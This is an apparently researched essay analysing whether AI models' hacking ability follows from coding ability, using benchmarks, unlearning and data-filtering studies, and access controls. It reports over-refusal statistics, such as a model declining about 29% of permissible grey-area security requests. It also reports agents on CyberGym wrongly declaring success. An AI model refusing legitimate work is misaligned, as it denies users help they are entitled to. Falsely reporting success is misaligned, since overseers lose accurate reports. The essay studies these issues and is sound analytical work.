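GPT-6 Astra had the best cyber results of any model when it came out in September 2026, but it ranked lower on coding and general tests in the tables OpenAI published with it. The two indexes in the table below come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

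| Test | Skill | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Cyber | 42.4% | 30.3% | 30.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Cyber | 88.0% | 55.9% | 12.5% |
| Coding Agent Index | Coding | 67.0 | 65.1 | 67.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 57.9% | 37.3% | – |
| Intelligence Index | General | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |

Astra ranked third of five on the Coding Agent Index, behind Claude Fable 5 (68.1) and Fable 5.1, and fourth on the Intelligence Index. A model can evidently lead on hacking without leading on coding or general ability, although Astra was only 1.1 points behind first place on coding.

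Comparing Astra with Fable 5.1 probably exaggerates the difference in their hacking skill. OpenAI ran the main cyber tests with Astra's production safeguards off, while Anthropic's public models often refuse cyber tasks. Claude Fable 5 refused every Cybench challenge in one study, so Fable 5.1's 12.5% on SRE-Bench may partly reflect refusals.

Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol avoids most of this problem, because both come from OpenAI. Astra scored far higher on cyber but gained only 1.9 points on the Coding Agent Index and 0.3 on the Intelligence Index. On Terminal-Bench, however, a coding test of practical command-line work, Astra's odds of success were 2.3 times Sol's. That is a larger gain than on one cyber test, ExploitGym (1.7 times), though smaller than on another, SRE-Bench (5.8 times).

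Terminal-Bench may be closer to a hacking test than other coding benchmarks are, because CTF agents also work at a command line. GPT-6.2 Astra outperformed GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest range by working faster and at lower cost, but that result alone doesn't show whether its coding improved by a similar amount.

### Coding or general ability as the better predictor

Coding involves several skills, so one score can't describe it. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark of code-writing tasks, compared six categories of programming across nine models and six languages. The rank correlations between categories ranged from 0.16 to 0.74, with the lowest between using programming interfaces and understanding what a piece of code is for. Since two kinds of programming can be this weakly correlated, a weak correlation between a coding test and a cyber test doesn't show that hacking is separate from programming.

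The scaffold also adds noise to the comparison, because it can suit one test better than another. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* finds that adding an agent scaffold changes CTF scores more than moving to the next model generation does.

One way to hold general ability roughly fixed is to compare models with similar ECI scores. This table sets the general scores from Epoch AI beside the number of ExploitGym tasks each model solved in the benchmark's main experiment:

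| Model | General score (ECI) | ExploitGym tasks solved (of 898) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 158.2 | 120 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.1 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.3 | 15 |
| GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 4 |

The rank correlation is 0.54 over all six models but −0.6 without the most and least capable ones. The four in the middle are within 1.4 points of each other on general ability, and each score is uncertain by several points, so their order is mostly noise. The table does show that models of about equal general ability can differ almost eightfold in the number of exploits they build.

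Better coding doesn't seem to explain these differences. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude, including recent ones, do better on software engineering than their general scores predict. If GPT-5.4's coding is in line with its general score, Opus 4.7 should be the better coder, yet it solved 7 tasks while GPT-5.4 solved 54. Part of the gap may come from Opus 4.7 stopping early. On AISI's expert-level challenges, the two models were only about four points apart.

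CAISI's results allow a more direct comparison, because one evaluator tested the same models on cyber, coding and science. Correlations calculated from its published scores are as follows:

| Test | Skill | Correlation with CTF-Archive (5 models) | Correlation with ExploitBench (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Coding | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Coding | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 0.83 | 0.99 |
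| GPQA Diamond | Science | 0.89 | 0.36 |

One of the two coding tests is the best predictor of CTF-Archive scores, and the other is the worst. A science test is the best predictor of ExploitBench scores. The two cyber benchmarks have a correlation of only 0.78 with each other. All of these figures are very uncertain. With five models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.68 runs from about −0.5 to 0.98, and CAISI had to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's CTF-Archive score from a subset of the tasks.

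A proper test would need far more models, about 85 with scores for coding, cyber and general ability, to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 between coding and cyber. The general measure would also have to be independent of the other two. The ECI isn't, because it includes Cybench, ExploitBench and several programming tests, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The cyber index also overlaps with coding, because one of its tests is a programming task, turning plain English into shell commands.

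Coding and cyber scores are strongly correlated across models released over several years. A correlation of around 0.7 to 0.9 is a reasonable guess, because that is typical of AI benchmarks and close to what Ren and colleagues found for cyber knowledge. The correlation is much weaker among models released within a few months of each other, and a coding score can't reliably show which of two leading models is better at hacking. There is no good evidence yet that coding predicts cyber scores better than general ability does. Results from PortBench and Terminal-Bench suggest that some kinds of practical programming might, but SWE-Bench Verified, one of the most widely used coding tests, predicts cyber scores no better than a set of science questions does.

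## The argument that hacking skill is a by-product of programming skill

Models that program well usually hack well too, and there are three plausible reasons. First, hacking and programming may both consist largely of reading unfamiliar code, writing small programs and working out why something fails. Second, better reasoning or the ability to keep track of a long task could improve both skills, even if they had little else in common. Third, developers may train their models on both kinds of task.

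Suppose a developer trains a model only on ordinary programming. If shared skills explain the link between coding and hacking ability, the model should also get better at hacking. If a common cause explains the link, the model's hacking should improve only as far as the training also improves its reasoning or persistence. If joint training explains the link, the model's hacking should hardly change. All three explanations could be partly true.

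The by-product argument says that hacking skill appears without anyone aiming for it:

1. Solving a CTF challenge consists largely of reading, writing, running and debugging code.
2. Training a model for general coding improves those abilities.
3. Cyber scores have risen without cyber-specific training.
4. Further progress in coding will therefore bring further progress in hacking.

If the argument is right, a developer that only wants a better programming assistant will also produce a better hacker.

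### Who makes the argument

Anthropic made the best-known version of the claim when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities", which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They added that the same improvements made the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them.

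AISI made a more cautious statement after testing GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI said that if cyber skill is emerging as a by-product of wider gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, further increases could follow quickly. The Decoder left out the "if" and reported the by-product explanation as AISI's view.

Both organisations attribute hacking skill to reasoning and autonomy as well as coding. Gains in reasoning and autonomy could improve both hacking and programming. The organisations' claim is therefore broader than the four-step argument and would not be refuted by evidence against a special role for coding.

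When OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, a model for programming work, it said it was preparing as though each new model could reach the "High" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. That precaution is sensible whether or not hacking skill is a by-product of programming skill.

### How much of a CTF challenge is programming

Much of what an agent does during a cyber test looks like ordinary programming. Wang and colleagues compared programming and CTF scaffolds on CyberGym and counted the commands that agents issued. Most of the common commands searched for files or displayed their contents, although the CTF scaffolds ran Python more often. All the scaffolds had similar success rates, so agents evidently didn't need special hacking software for this work.

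However, the commands show how agents spend their time, not what makes a task hard. In another CyberGym experiment, which tests difficulty more directly, GPT-4.1 triggered the intended flaw in about 9.4% of tasks when given a short description of it, but in only 3.5% without one. The agent had to produce the same kind of input either way, so much of the difficulty lay in knowing what to look for. The comparison exaggerates this somewhat, because an agent with no description might find a different flaw and get no credit for it.

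CTF categories provide a rough test of whether programming skill decides success. Reverse engineering and binary exploitation deal most directly with programs. If programming were also the main obstacle in the other categories, one might expect good programmers to do especially well in these two.

The published results don't show this. In both *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* and the contest run by Tang and colleagues, models were comparatively strong in cryptography and forensics instead. That evidence is weak and may be out of date, since GPT-6 Astra scored 88% on SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test.

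Even reverse engineering and binary exploitation differ from most programming. A developer usually has the source code and wants the program to behave as intended. Reverse engineering is done without the source code, and binary exploitation involves making a program do something its developer never intended. Training on ordinary code may help a model read a program without teaching it to look for unintended behaviour.

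Analyses of failed attempts point to other weaknesses. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, where agents attacked complete virtual machines, some agents broke into an ordinary user's account and then searched for the flag without trying to gain administrator rights. Agents also rarely saved intermediate results, so they repeated work. Basic tool use and knowledge of the available software were not the main problems.

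Wang and colleagues found similar problems on CyberGym. In about 30% of GPT-4.1's runs, the agent gave up early or wrongly declared success. In 19%, it wrote out a very long input character by character instead of generating it with a short expression, and often exceeded its token limit. Writing out the input is a programming mistake, but the other failures came from not persisting or not checking the result.

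The first step of the argument therefore correctly describes what agents do in a CTF challenge, but it is wrong about why they fail. An agent that can't read or write code will solve few challenges. Among agents that can code, planning, memory and persistence seem to explain many of the differences in performance. Those abilities also matter in long programming tasks, which is consistent with a common cause behind hacking and programming performance.

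### Coding specialists on CyberGym

The second step seems almost certainly true as stated, since training for coding should improve a model's ability to read, write and debug code. Researchers need to test whether the improvement carries over to hacking.

Wang and colleagues tested SWE-Gym-32B, R2E-Gym-32B and OpenHands-LM-32B on CyberGym. Other researchers had tuned these 32-billion-parameter models for SWE-bench, a test in which a model repairs reported problems in real software. None of the three solved more than 2.0% of the CyberGym tasks.

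| Model | CyberGym tasks solved (of 1,507) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 270 | 17.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 180 | 11.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 141 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 117 | 7.8% |
| o4-mini | 37 | 2.5% |
| Each of the three coding specialists | at most 30 | 2.0% or less |

The scaffold is unlikely to explain the low scores. All the models in the table ran in OpenHands, a general programming scaffold, and the three specialists had been tuned to work in it, which should have helped them if anything. All the models also had the same limit of 100 steps.

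The tasks in SWE-bench and CyberGym differ a lot. SWE-bench uses Python projects, and its repairs often involve a small change in one place. CyberGym consists almost entirely of C and C++ projects, with a median of 387,491 lines of code. The agent has to write an input that passes through the program and reaches the flaw, so it must understand how distant parts of the code interact. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two benchmarks complement each other, and that success on one generalises poorly to the other.

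This is good evidence that training a small model to repair Python software doesn't produce a capable hacker. It is much weaker evidence that coding training doesn't help with hacking, for three reasons:

- Wang and colleagues didn't test the models from which the specialists were made. If one of those solved 1% of the tasks before tuning and 2% afterwards, training on code had doubled its score.
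- The specialists were probably much smaller than the leading closed models. The two general-purpose open-weight models in the study were also far larger, so there was no general model of similar size to compare them with.
- The specialists were good at SWE-bench for their size, but they were not the best programmers in the study. R2E-Gym-32B solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified, well below the leading closed models of the time.

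The last point means that the results could even fit the by-product argument, because the weaker programmers were also the weaker hackers.

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* also included three models made for programming. GPT-5.1 Codex Max completed 35% of the checkpoints, Devstral 2512 completed 21% and Grok Code Fast 1 completed 12%. Together they averaged 23%, compared with about 15% for the other seven models, but without GPT-5.1 Codex Max the coding models' average falls to 16.5%. Grok Code Fast 1 also stopped after an average of only 23 of a possible 60 steps. Coding specialisation alone is evidently a weak predictor of how well a model will do.

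Stronger evidence for a common cause comes from varying how much a single model reasons. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5's CyberGym score from 7.7% to 22.0%, as described earlier. The model's training was unchanged, so the gain came from better use of its existing knowledge of code and security. The three other models in that comparison gained only modestly from more reasoning.

### Whether cyber scores rose without cyber training

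Mythos Preview is the main evidence for the third step because its gains were so large. Carlini and colleagues compared it with older models on about a thousand open-source projects. They started one run at each of roughly 7,000 points where a program takes in data, and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale, from an ordinary crash to full control of the program.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each produced around 250 to 275 crashes at the lowest two levels and one at level three. Mythos Preview produced 595 at the lowest two levels, roughly twice as many as either older model, and a handful at levels three and four. It also took full control of ten programs, which is level five, while the older models never reached that level.

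Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A model could therefore be good at the parts of security work closest to programming and still be very poor at exploitation.

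A general improvement can cause such a jump without special training in exploitation if exploits take many steps, because small failure rates compound, as they do in a long network attack. For a 20-step exploit, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 95% would raise the share of finished exploits from about 1% to about 36%.

That example is invented, but it may help explain why Mythos Preview rose so far above the cyber trend while barely changing the software trend. Anthropic described the model as a striking advance on many benchmarks, not only those for security.

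Anthropic's statement that it "did not explicitly train" the model for these capabilities rules out a deliberate effort to teach them, but the training data could still have included material about security. Public text includes CTF write-ups, security research and the code of old exploits, and ordinary programming work includes fixing security flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* restated this as the stronger claim that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks.

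Anthropic's statement supports the third step if that step means only that nobody set out to teach exploitation. It doesn't support the claim that a model can learn to hack from ordinary code alone. To judge that claim, outsiders would need to know how much security material the model saw and how its scores would change without it.

OpenAI's recent models are weaker evidence for the by-product argument. According to Fast Company Middle East, GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI trained directly to find software vulnerabilities. If OpenAI continued this training for GPT-5.5, which came out later, it could account for some of that model's cyber skill. AISI therefore had good reason to state the by-product explanation conditionally.

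The word "emergent" can also be misleading. Z.ai used it for GLM-5.3's cyber skill, writing in the model card that the skill had developed faster than expected as the company scaled up post-training. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had also let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. The skill was therefore not purely a by-product, though the size of the gain may have been a surprise.

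### What training on cyber tasks adds

GLM-5.3 differs from GLM-5.2 only in its post-training, so comparing the two also gives some idea of what happens when a developer trains for coding and security together. The table below uses the scores for both models from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model card. The last column divides GLM-5.3's odds of success by GLM-5.2's, which makes it easier to compare tests with different starting scores.

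| Test | Skill | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Coding | 4.6% | 28.3% | 8.2 times |
| SWE-Marathon | Coding | 19.4% | 42.5% | 3.1 times |
| DeepSWE | Coding | 46.2% | 66.9% | 2.4 times |
| NL2Repo | Coding | 48.9% | 58.0% | 1.4 times |
| ExploitGym, two hours | Exploiting flaws | 3.3% | 12.1% | 4.0 times |
| ExploitBench | Exploiting flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 3.7 times |
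| CyberGym | Triggering known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 1.6 times |
| AutomationBench | Other agent tasks | 26.2% | 48.2% | 2.6 times |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions | 54.7% | 62.5% | 1.4 times |

The exploitation scores rose more than most other scores, which suggests that cyber practice may have added to the gains from general progress. But the largest gain was on a coding test, Terminal-Bench 3.0. The score on CyberGym, which measures something closer to the skill Z.ai reportedly set out to improve, rose less than the scores on most of the coding tests. Either the practice also covered exploitation, or much of the exploitation gain came from other parts of the training.

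ExploitBench's score includes partial credit, so the odds calculated from it are only a rough guide. Every coding score in the table rose, so there is no sign that cyber training made the model worse at programming. But the table can't show whether cyber training improved programming, because Z.ai improved both skills at once. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used a larger and more varied set of practice environments than for GLM-5.2 and has not disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3. To measure how much the cyber tasks contributed, Z.ai would have to train a second copy of the model in the same way without them.

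GPT-5.3-Codex shows much less benefit, even though OpenAI trained it directly on vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it only matched GPT-5.2-Codex on professional-level CTF challenges. On CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on real web applications, it scored 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's challenges three times each, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts.

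The training may have helped in ways these tests could not measure. OpenAI counts a CTF challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, so a model's score does not rise if it becomes more reliable on challenges it could already solve. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its main cyber tests, which include a simulated network. OpenAI attributes this partly to greater consistency, but three extra successes on CVE-Bench are weak evidence that the model was more consistent.

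The flat CTF score also counts against the by-product argument. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) calls the model the most capable coding agent to date and reports that it codes better than its predecessor. If better coding reliably produced better hacking, the CTF score would probably have risen, unless the unsolved challenges were broken or far too hard. A comparison of two models can't rule out a link, but better coding evidently doesn't raise every cyber score.

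Researchers have also built training material specifically for hacking. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) turns public CTF challenges into working environments and records agents' runs in them as training data, adapting a method that had already worked for software-engineering agents. An expert can take up to an hour to set up a challenge by hand, while the automated system takes half a second on average. Because cyber practice is now so easy to add to training, it is harder to assume that a new model has had none.

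*Cyber-Zero* (2025) generates training data by simulating solution attempts from published write-ups, without running the challenges. The paper notes that the simulated computer may give unrealistic output because no real machine checks the commands. Its tests include InterCode-CTF and NYU CTF Bench, which also come from public competitions. A higher score on them is good evidence of new skill only if the training data excludes solutions to the test challenges.

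A newer project, *Feyospace-v1* (2026), trains models for cyber work and compares them on CyberGym and several sets of CTF challenges. These comparisons can show whether a model has become better at hacking, but testing whether its programming has also changed would require ordinary coding tests before and after the cyber training. In the CyberGym comparison, the closed models' scores come from their developers, while the open models all run in one common set-up, so small gaps between the two groups mean little.

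### The explanation that survives

The best-supported explanation for why the strongest models have improved at both programming and hacking is a shared cause. More reasoning nearly tripled GPT-5's score on a cyber test without any change to the model. Agents that failed often had the necessary tools but lacked persistence or a workable plan. A modest improvement in reliability can also produce a large jump on exploits with many steps, which would explain how Mythos Preview improved so much without training aimed at exploitation.

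Shared skills are also part of the explanation, because a model that can't read code or write a script can't do much on most of these tests. But they don't seem to be the whole explanation. Opus 4.6 could find and fix flaws that it could almost never exploit, and some models made for programming were no better at hacking than general-purpose ones.

Joint training is harder to assess. It almost certainly matters for some recent models, since both OpenAI and Z.ai have trained on security tasks, but neither has published a comparison that isolates its effect. It may explain part of the difference on ExploitGym between models with similar general ability, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but so could scaffolds, refusals or how long each model keeps working.

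The argument's conclusion therefore needs a small change. Progress in reasoning and long-horizon work will probably bring progress in hacking, but a higher coding score alone is a poor reason to expect it. Even general progress won't produce equal gains in hacking. According to Epoch AI, Claude Mythos 5 scored only modestly higher than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks.

Cyber scores would probably keep rising even if joint training were the main cause, because developers want models that can find and repair flaws. Developers could still limit the gains from joint training by no longer giving models cyber tasks to practise on, but they can't easily limit the gains from better reasoning and persistence without also making the models worse at programming.

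## Whether cyber skill can be lowered while coding skill is kept

Two skills are separable if a developer can change one without changing the other. Testing for separability is a stronger test of whether cyber and coding skill are entangled than correlating their scores across models, since those scores could rise together merely because developers have always improved both skills. Testing for separability means changing a single model and measuring both skills. If its cyber skill falls and its coding skill does not, the two are not the same ability.

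Hacking could still depend on programming even if a method lowered cyber skill and preserved coding skill. If hacking takes programming plus other knowledge, such as how to turn a memory error into control of a program, removing that other knowledge would lower cyber scores and leave coding scores alone. But a model that kept it would probably still hack better as its programming improved. We would learn even less from a failed attempt, because the method may have been clumsy.

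*Reveal and Release* (2025) ran this kind of test on another pair of skills, trying to remove a model's coding ability while keeping its mathematical ability. Earlier work had found that the two activate overlapping neurons. The model's score on a set of short programming problems fell to zero, but it could still solve school mathematics problems. A model can therefore sometimes lose one of two overlapping skills and keep the other, at least on simple tests.

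A fair test would compare the same model with and without the change meant to lower its hacking skill, on both cyber and coding tasks. The tasks should include agentic ones, since a model can lose the ability to answer security quiz questions and still solve a CTF challenge. The model must be good enough at hacking before the change for a drop to be measurable, and a refusal shouldn't count as a loss of skill. How well the test can show that coding skill was kept also depends on the number of coding tasks. With 500 tasks and a success rate of 80%, one standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a loss of a point or two.

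### Unlearning and the WMDP questions

Unlearning means altering a trained model to remove particular knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that most work on cyber unlearning still uses, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy mentioned earlier. Its cyber questions follow the stages of an attack: gathering information about a target, finding a flaw and preparing an exploit, launching it, and keeping control afterwards. Some require reading source code or the low-level instructions of a compiled program, and a few involve writing a very simple exploit. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average.

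Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method, CUT, which changes a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads. They first recorded how the activations differ when a prompt calls the model a novice at a subject and when it calls the model an expert. Further training then pushed the activations on hazardous text in the novice direction, and a second term in the training objective penalised any change on Wikipedia text. The objective was

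L = L_forget + α · L_retain

where α sets how much weight the method gives to preserving everything else.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Both studies measured general ability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Model and method | Cyber questions, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
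|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CUT | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, CUT | 45.8% → 29.2% | 72.9% → 69.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, gated redirection | 43.1% → 26.5% | 58.9% → 58.1% |

CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's cyber score to the level of guessing and its MMLU score by 1.5 points. Some of the MMLU loss may come from removing biology knowledge, which Li and colleagues did at the same time. An older method, LLMU, lowered the same model's cyber score by only 4.7 points and its MMLU score by 13.3. Anyone who had tried only LLMU might have concluded that security knowledge could not be separated from general knowledge.

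After CUT, Zephyr-7B kept its score on MMLU's college computer science questions but lost much of its score on computer security, including on introductory material that Li and colleagues had wanted it to keep. They ran no programming benchmark, so the computer science questions are the study's closest measure of coding. They are only a rough measure, because they don't require the model to write a working program.

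The models also had little cyber skill to lose. A model that could answer 24% of the questions and guessed the rest would score about 43%, which was Zephyr-7B's score before unlearning. Open models of that period solved none of the NYU CTF challenges, so an agentic test would probably have given zero both before and after unlearning.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have improved the methods for lowering cyber skill more than the ways of measuring the effect. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) turned the WMDP cyber material into questions and answers, and trained a model to do badly on the offensive questions while still answering those on general computing. Scores on the offensive questions fell greatly, while scores on MMLU and the benign computing questions changed little. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) removed biological, cyber and chemical knowledge from three small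 models and found that removing one kind interfered little with the others.

These results bear on a disagreement about how models store knowledge. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, describe knowledge as distributed and entangled across a model's parameters, which would make it difficult to remove one part without affecting others. *Where, What, and How to Forget* found instead that each hazardous capability depended mostly on a restricted set of components. That finding supports the view that capabilities can be separated, but it comes from models of roughly four to eight billion parameters and concerns the kind of knowledge that WMDP covers. Carrying out a long attack may use much more of the model than answering a question about one.

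A single quiz score can mislead even as a measure of knowledge. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) divided cyber knowledge into separate concepts and tested several unlearning methods on two models. The overall score could fall as intended while some critical knowledge remained, and that may be enough for an attacker.

*UNBIND* (2026) comes closer to a fair test of whether coding skill is kept, because it reports programming scores before and after the intervention. It cut models' reproduction of selected code by 97.3% to 99.1%, and the models solved at most two fewer problems on one programming benchmark and six fewer on another. But it was designed to stop models from repeating memorised code, for copyright or security reasons, which is a much smaller change than removing the skill of attacking programs.

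### Leaving security out of the training data

A developer can also filter the training data so that the model never learns the material. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) came close to testing whether cyber skill can be separated from coding skill, because they removed security papers and kept ordinary code. They trained their models on 2.4 billion tokens of code, along with web text and general research papers. The four restricted subjects were virology, nuclear physics, the programming language Lisp, and cybersecurity, with about 40 million tokens each. The cybersecurity data consisted of papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems.

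They compared filtering with their own method, GRAM, which adds a small module to each layer of the model for every restricted subject. Training directs most of what the model learns about a subject into that subject's module, which the developer can later switch off. The result approximates a model that never saw the restricted text.

Roland and colleagues scored each model by its compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts text only as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. On the general material, filtered models had an average ratio of 0.99, so removing the restricted subjects barely reduced performance, and GRAM did nearly as well. As the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, filtering and GRAM reduced performance on the restricted subjects more strongly, while the loss on everything else stayed small. Larger models evidently did not make up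 for the missing papers by learning more from general text and code.

This is the best published evidence that security knowledge can be separated from ordinary code during training. However, it measures how well a model predicts text, such as research papers on networking, not how well it performs tasks such as breaking into a network. Code made up only 15% of the general material, so an average over that material could hide a modest loss in programming. The scaling results also combine cybersecurity with nuclear physics and Lisp.

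Filtering can remove only the material that has been identified. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the data, filtered models still reached a ratio of 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. Incomplete labels are a particular problem for cyber because security lessons are scattered through the bug fixes, tests and comments in ordinary code. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) warns that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, which has both harmful and legitimate uses. Biology is probably easier to filter, since a programming assistant needs little virology. *DETER* (2026) cites earlier work in which the effect of filtering out biothreat data persisted through extensive further training.

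Reflection AI has published both CTF and coding results for Beam, a large open-weight model. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company excluded operational attack material, such as collections of exploits and malware source code, from Beam's training data and trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests. Irregular supplied 50 private challenges for testing Beam, ten of them long scenarios.

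Beam solved nine of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. It solved the second-highest number of hard challenges among the models tested, but not the single expert one. Overall, it did better than the other Western open models and worse than the leading open ones. It ranked about the same in coding. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it scored 80.1%, compared with 63.8% and 56.4% for two other Western models, 81.0% for GLM-5.2 and 88.2% for GLM-5.3.

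If filtering had greatly reduced Beam's hacking skill, Beam would probably have ranked lower on the CTF challenges than on coding. It didn't, so leaving out the most obviously offensive material seems to have had a limited effect. The easy challenges are a possible exception, since most models solved all or nearly all of them and Beam missed five. Refusals, gaps in specific knowledge, or the scaffold, which Reflection AI had not tuned for security work, could explain that. There is no unfiltered Beam for comparison, so filtering may also have held back a model that would otherwise have been an unusually good hacker.

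### Claude Opus 4.7

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, one of its leading models, in April 2026, it said that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. The announcement does not describe the method or the size of any effect. ITPro reported that Anthropic appeared to have toned down these capabilities, but the word "experimented" does not establish whether the efforts worked.

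Opus 4.7 was clearly better at coding than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but its cyber skill hardly changed. Its score on a test of command-line coding rose from 65.4% to 69.4%, according to Kami Labs' *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks*, and Anthropic quotes a customer who measured a 13% improvement on 93 coding tasks. On CyberGym, the score went from 73.8% to 73.1%. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the model's system card, also judged the two models' cyber skill to be similar.

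The fall on CyberGym, about 11 of the benchmark's 1,507 tasks, is too small to mean much by itself. Anthropic had originally reported 67% for Opus 4.6, so it presumably changed how it ran the test afterwards, and that change moved the score about ten times as much as the switch to the new model did.

Opus 4.7's odds of success on the command-line test rose by a factor of 1.2. The same rise on CyberGym would have taken its score to about 77%, so it finished roughly four points below where its coding gains might have put it. A mild selective reduction could explain this gap, but the gap could also have occurred without one. GPT-5.3-Codex showed a similar pattern, although OpenAI had been trying to make it better at security. Opus 4.7 also lost about four points on a test of web browsing, a skill Anthropic had not said it was trying to reduce. Kami Labs considers both drops almost certainly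 deliberate but offers no evidence beyond the scores.

On ExploitGym, Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.6 but also spent much less time on each task. A model trained to hold back from building exploits might well stop early, so the training could explain the short runs, but so could an unrelated change in how long the model keeps working. Anthropic could settle this by publishing cyber and coding scores for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the effort to reduce its cyber skill. Until then, the comparison with Opus 4.6 shows that a developer can release a model that is better at coding and no better at hacking, but not that selective training was the reason.

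### Whether attack and defence need the same knowledge

Even a successful reduction could do harm, because defenders also use cyber skill. Someone who repairs a flaw has to recognise it, understand how an attacker could reach it, and check that the repair works, often by trying to trigger the flaw again. Li and colleagues acknowledge that removing security knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers, and their own method damaged the model's knowledge of introductory computer security. Other programmers would be worse off too, since a model that can't recognise a dangerous mistake is more likely to write one.

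The argument for lowering only exploitation skill is that building an exploit takes skills that repairing a flaw does not. A programmer can fix a memory error without knowing how to use it to take over the machine. Opus 4.6 was skilled at repair but weak at exploitation, which fits this distinction. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* describes a similar gap in Opus 5, a model from July 2026, which identified vulnerabilities about as well as Anthropic's Mythos model but exploited far fewer of them. On the Firefox test, Opus 5 had almost as many partial successes as Mythos, but its number of full successes was only about halfway between those of Mythos and the older Opus 4.8.

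If exploit development depends on specialised knowledge, a developer could try to remove that knowledge and leave the ability to find flaws intact. If it depends mainly on persistence and careful reasoning over many steps, reducing exploit skill would probably damage coding too. Opus 5's results on ExploitGym give some support to the second possibility, because it did well with a two-hour limit but fell behind Mythos 5 with six hours. A lack of specialised knowledge should have hurt its two-hour results too, although harder exploits may require both more time and more of that knowledge.

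Defenders also need some exploits. Penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack their systems, use exploits to show that a weakness is real, and security teams use them to decide which of many flaws to repair first. Lowering only a model's skill at exploitation would hinder these defenders less than a general loss of security knowledge, but it would still hinder them.

### Restricting access instead

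The alternative is to leave the skill in the model and control who can use it. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with safeguards that automatically detect and block requests suggesting prohibited or high-risk cyber uses. Security professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program for legitimate work such as vulnerability research and penetration testing. Mythos Preview, the stronger model, went only to selected partners. OpenAI also vets some users. GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher on Cybench after account verification, which suggests that a model can keep much of its cyber skill even when most users can't access it.

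*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues for access controls over unlearning. Unlearning removes the same knowledge whether the user is a burglar or a locksmith. Capabilities are also hard to define, to remove without side effects and to trace to particular training data. Access controls avoid these problems, but they require the developer to verify who its customers are and what they intend, which small organisations or independent researchers may find harder to prove than a large security firm.

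Refusals also hinder legitimate users. In Reflection AI's tests across 15 kinds of harm, including cyber attacks, Beam declined or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests but answered only 70.8% of permissible requests in a grey area. Much security work falls in that area, because both attackers and defenders can ask how an attack works.

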